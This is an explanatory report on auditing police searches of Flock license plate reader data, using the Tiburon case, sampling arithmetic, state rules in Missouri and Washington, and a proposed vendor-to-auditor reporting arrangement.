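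Staying silent about misuse is also risky for a vendor, because outsiders may find it later. The Ark, a newspaper in Tiburon, California, counted 53 cities in 20 states that had rejected or canceled Flock contracts in the year to March 2026. The risk of losing contracts gives Flock a reason to prevent forbidden searches, but also a reason to prevent embarrassing log entries, which is easier. The Ark reports that many California agencies have stopped adding their own words to the offense they pick from Flock's menu. Phrases like "DEA assist" therefore disappear from the log even if officers keep running the same searches, so a drop in suspicious entries is weak evidence that a vendor's enforcement works.

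Contract penalties only partly correct these incentives. According to The Marshall Project (2026), Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, negotiated penalties of $22,000 to $70,000 for each unauthorized disclosure, but they do not cover misuse by its own police. Flock therefore has a strong reason to get the suburb's sharing settings right, but it would owe nothing for ignoring an officer who broke the rules. Flock would also be the most likely to discover a wrong setting, and reporting it could cost the company $70,000.

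### Who could check

| Checker | What it can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Its own logs, case files and staff | Its leaders may want the forbidden use |
| City auditor or oversight board | Logs, contracts and public hearings | May depend on police for the case files |
| State auditor or attorney general | Legal powers over many agencies | Can examine only a few at a time |
| Independent assessor | Test searches and access to the software | Whoever pays may limit the work |
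| Courts | Orders to produce records | Act only after someone brings a case |
| The public | Records requests | Sees only what the city releases |

An agency's own audit is the cheapest check, and it works best when the department wants to catch the person responsible. The Columbia, Missouri, Police Department's *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) and Fixed Camera Sites* (2026) puts the assistant chief for investigations in charge of the system and its quarterly audits, which the professional standards bureau helps conduct. The bureau's involvement is useful, but the official who runs the system still helps audit it.

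State officials are more independent of the police, but the Illinois audit that uncovered federal access to license plate data covered only 12 agencies. An independent assessor, ideally paid by the council, could examine both the vendor and the police. Binding the assessor to secrecy would also address much of the objection that Italy's intelligence agencies raised when they refused to let their spyware supplier check their logs.

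Courts can compel both sides to hand over records, but the law may not punish the conduct those records reveal. In September 2026, police officials in San Jose said an officer had searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she was. The department fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's laws on unauthorized searches do not cover plate reader data, Lartey (2026) reported in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*.

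Members of the public have found problems that no official was looking for. EFF read audit logs from around the country and found that more than 80 agencies had used language stereotyping Romani people in their searches, according to Techdirt. A vendor that checked the same logs only for immigration terms would have missed those searches.

### An audit, step by step

Tiburon, a small town north of San Francisco, is one of the few places where a police audit can be compared with an outside one. Its police chief, Michelle Jean, checked other agencies' searches of the town's cameras from July to December 2025 for any made on behalf of federal agencies. The Ark then checked the same period.

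An auditor needs the date and time of each search, the officer, the agency, the plate, the stated reason, the case number and the camera networks searched. A record of blocked attempts would help too. The reason can be short. Police1, a news site for police, recommends linking each search to something like a case number, a dispatch call or a supervisor-approved operation.

Tiburon no longer gets all of these fields. California law requires agencies to keep a record that includes the username and the plate or other data searched, but Flock has removed both from the logs of outside searches that it shows camera owners. Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, told The Ark that the removal puts Flock's clients in breach of the law. Even if the searching agency still has the full record, as Flock might answer, Tiburon's auditor would have to ask that agency about each search, and checking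 just 1% of them would take about 2,000 calls a month. Without the plate, the auditor also cannot see whether an officer has looked up the same car 100 times.

**The auditor should get the log from someone who cannot change it.** The auditor should have both a department's log of its own officers' searches and a camera owner's log of outside searches, because each can reveal breaches that the other misses. The city should also keep its own copy, because the vendor may not keep one, as Mountain View found. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Audit Protocols* require the department to keep its audit trail for at least two years. Logs need to be kept much longer than images of cars, because misuse is often discovered months later.

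A vendor checking its own enforcement has to choose which searches to examine. Jean searched the log for terms such as "ICE," "DEA" and "federal." Those terms would have found about 500 searches, while The Ark found 16,029 by 41 agencies. Much of the difference came from joint task forces, in which local officers work with federal agents. Nick Hidalgo, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, believes any use of the data in a joint investigation counts as illegal sharing. Rick Navarro, the police chief of nearby Mill Valley, says officers on such teams may use the data as long as they don't pass it to their federal partners. Many of the 16,029 searches are therefore at most disputed breaches.

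The newspaper's more damaging finding doesn't depend on that dispute. Jean's audit missed 22 of the 41 agencies, and 18 of those 22 had log entries containing terms on her own list. The newspaper could not verify five of the agencies she had flagged, so neither count is a perfect benchmark.

For each search in the sample, the auditor should ask for the case file and compare it with the stated reason, checking that the case was open, that the officer was working on it and that it explains why the officer searched for that car. At about 3 a.m. on February 11, 2026, a Tiburon sergeant ran 12 searches in half an hour and gave vehicle theft and a suspicious vehicle as the reason. The Ark checked police statistics, dispatch logs and a public crime map, and found no report of a stolen car in Tiburon or neighboring Belvedere in the previous ten months. This does not prove misuse, because the car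 could have been stolen elsewhere, but a case number would probably have settled the question in minutes.

**The result should go to someone who can act on it.** Jean wrote to 21 agencies in January and gave them 30 days to explain their searches. After the deadline, the town had no record of any reply or of any referral to the attorney general. By March 23 it had cut off ten agencies, but 29 of the 41 that The Ark identified still had access. Meanwhile, the town added agencies faster than it removed them, and the number with access rose from 132 in July to 199. The chief had chosen the search terms, judged the results and decided what to do about them, and nobody outside the department had to approve any of it.

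### How many searches to examine

Suppose that 0.1% of searches are unlawful and an auditor picks 1,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one unlawful search is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of searches that are unlawful and *n* is the number of searches in the sample. Each search has a 0.999 chance of being lawful, so the chance that all 1,000 are lawful is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one unlawful search.

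An unlawful search in the sample is no use if the auditor doesn't recognize it. If half of the unlawful searches carry a plausible false reason, an auditor who reads only the log can recognize the other half, which is 0.05% of all searches. The chance of noticing one is then:

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one, the auditor would need about 6,000 searches instead of 3,000. Checking case files would expose some of the false reasons.

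An auditor's sample can contain no unlawful searches even when many occurred. Outside agencies searched Tiburon's data about 1.22 million times in six months. If 0.1% of those searches, or more than 1,200, had been unlawful, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would still have had a 37% chance of finding none of them.

Tiburon's policy is to check at least five outside searches a month. The Ark flagged about 1.3% of all searches, so five chosen at random would have about a 6% chance of including a flagged one. Over six months, the chance would be about one in three.

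The formula works best when unlawful searches are spread evenly, but Tiburon's were not. The sheriff's offices of Riverside and Orange counties ran about 96% of the searches that the newspaper flagged. The other 39 agencies ran the remaining 550 or so, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 36% chance of including at least one of those. An auditor should therefore take some searches from every agency and add any that look odd, such as repeated searches for one plate. The random sample is still necessary because only it shows how common breaches are.

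At ten minutes each, checking 3,000 case files would take 500 hours, or about three people's work for a month. San Francisco had one employee for its whole surveillance ordinance. It would be more realistic to have software scan every logged reason and a person check 200 random case files a month, which would take about 33 hours. If 0.1% of searches were unlawful, a year of those checks would have about a 91% chance of including at least one unlawful search.

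### What audits find and what they miss

Audits find misuse when someone runs them. Flock's audit function led to the six dismissals in Savannah, and St. Charles County's case came to light within days. In Florida, reporters at TCPalm found a pattern of misuse in a sheriff's department's audit data that the department itself had apparently missed. Their finding led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice.

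There is much less evidence about breaches that a department's leaders want or tolerate, because it mostly depends on officers writing down the real reason for a search. In September 2025, for example, a Beverly Hills officer searched 18,000 cameras after a phone call from a federal drug agent, and recorded the agent's request in the log.

Officers can get past a keyword audit by leaving the reason blank, changing it, or using a term that nobody has thought to look for. Three Southern California agencies ran 4,220 searches of Tiburon's data with a reason that included "HIDTA," a federal program against drug trafficking. Flock's filter allowed the term, and it wasn't on Jean's list. Flock's mandatory audit tool looks for unusual behavior, so it could easily miss a term that officers use every day.

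### Missouri's monthly audits and Berkeley's 72 hours

On September 16, 2026, Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe signed an order setting minimum standards for license plate readers. Lartey reported that the new rules that followed two weeks later require agencies to audit searches monthly, officers to state a "legitimate purpose," and most records to be deleted within 30 days.

The audit rule has limited force. The order covers state agencies and local police that receive state funding, and only encourages other departments to comply, according to *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers* (Missouri Governor's Office, 2026). *Department of Public Safety News Releases* (Missouri Department of Public Safety, 2026) calls the department's document "best practices guidance." The summary of *Mo. Governor Unveils New Safeguards for Police License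 Plate Cameras* (Benchaabane, 2026) also describes the monthly audits as recommendations. Kehoe has asked legislators to turn the rules into law, with "very serious consequences" for people who break them.

The order has firmer rules for what happens after someone finds misuse. The department must begin disciplinary proceedings and report the case to the state's public safety director, who can act against the officer's license. But a department does not have to report anything if it finds no misuse or decides that a doubtful search was acceptable. Missouri could fix this by requiring a report on every audit, including the number of searches checked.

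The *Missouri Automatic License Plate Reader Regulation Act*, a bill introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives in 2026, would have agencies report each year to the Highway Patrol, which would publish statewide totals. The bill also regulates the Highway Patrol, so the patrol would be collecting its own report. It would be better to have a state auditor collect the reports.

Berkeley's police policy requires the police to tell city leaders within 72 hours when a federal agency has received camera data. That is soon enough for the city to turn off a sharing setting before many more searches go through, whereas a monthly audit might find the problem four weeks late. But a deadline does little unless someone is looking for breaches, so a city needs the audit as well. The police would also be reporting their own failure, which is a good reason to put the vendor under the same deadline.

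### Public access to images and logs

In November 2025 a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that images from the Flock cameras of Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley were public records even though Flock stored them. The ruling meant that a city could not avoid its disclosure duties by leaving its records with a vendor, but also that a stalker could ask for pictures of someone's car.

Washington has since adopted a plate reader law, Senate Bill 6002. According to *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Ban the Cams, police must delete the data after 21 days unless it is evidence. That leaves people three weeks to request most images. In the same bill, legislators also moved to exempt plate data from public records requests. Exempting images is sensible because they reveal much more about drivers than about the police. The exemption should not cover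 the search logs, which University of Washington Center for Human Rights researchers used to trace the Border Patrol's searches.

Search logs are sensitive too. A published plate could reveal that police suspect someone, and a case number could warn a suspect. The city could replace each plate with a random code that stays the same whenever that plate appears. Readers could then see that one officer had searched for the same car 300 times, but not whose car it was. The code has to be random because anyone could reverse a simple formula by trying every possible plate. The city could publish searches in open investigations once the case has closed or a fixed period has passed, as long as the city auditor sees them immediately.

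### Activity outside the vendor's system

If an officer reads a car's location to a federal agent over the phone, the auditor sees only the officer's search in the log. Similarly, search logs in Austin and New Orleans would not have included the face searches that Leander and Project NOLA ran for those cities' officers.

Private cameras create a similar gap. The Policing Project's *ALPRs A Roadmap for Regulation* (2024) points out that Flock also sells to homeowners' associations, which share their data with police. A city auditor may have no right to an association's records, and no council oversees the association.

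An auditor can find some of this hidden activity by starting with arrests instead of searches. For a random set of cases, the auditor would ask how police first identified the suspect, then look for a record of every step. If officers had a name and no witness or search explains how they got it, the auditor should follow up with an interview. The Washington Post did something similar in New Orleans. The method is slow, and it misses searches that never led to an arrest.

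Deleting data quickly makes the city less dependent on audits. Lartey reports that Wyoming lawmakers have considered a bill requiring police to delete a plate within three minutes unless it was relevant to an investigation or a violation of the law. Police would then lose a car's history if they identified the car only days after the crime.

### A reporting arrangement

The model contract clause already requires the vendor to check the log and report suspected breaches. The city also needs a way to find out whether the vendor is doing so. The following arrangement would add one:

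1. **A named recipient.** The vendor sends the complete log and a copy of every notice directly to the city auditor, not through the police. A city without an auditor appoints an outside one, whom the council pays.
2. **A deadline.** The vendor sends each notice within 72 hours of finding specific evidence. The auditor completes a separate random check every month.
3. **A right of reply.** The police have ten days to explain a suspect search and show the auditor the case file. If they dispute the meaning of the rule, the city attorney answers. The auditor publishes no accusation against an officer before the reply is due.
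4. **A public count.** Every three months, the auditor publishes the number of searches checked, questioned, explained, left unexplained and confirmed as breaches, along with what the city and the vendor did about them.

The ten days match the time the model clause gives the city attorney. Unexplained searches need their own line because silence should not count as an explanation. Tiburon would have had to publish 21 letters and no replies on record.

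The auditor should also publish how many of the confirmed breaches the vendor had already reported. Suppose the random checks over a year confirm ten breaches, and the vendor had reported four of them. Ten is too few to calculate a precise reporting rate, and some of the six unreported breaches may have carried false reasons that no vendor could have spotted from the log. But if the officer had typed "ICE" as the reason in five of those six, the vendor either did not read the log or chose not to report what it found. The city could then claim the payment the contract sets for missed checks or notices.

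Small towns could share an auditor. Tiburon, Belvedere and Mill Valley are in the same county, and many of the same outside agencies searched their cameras. One auditor with all three towns' logs could have questioned each of those agencies once, and would not have worked for any of the police chiefs.
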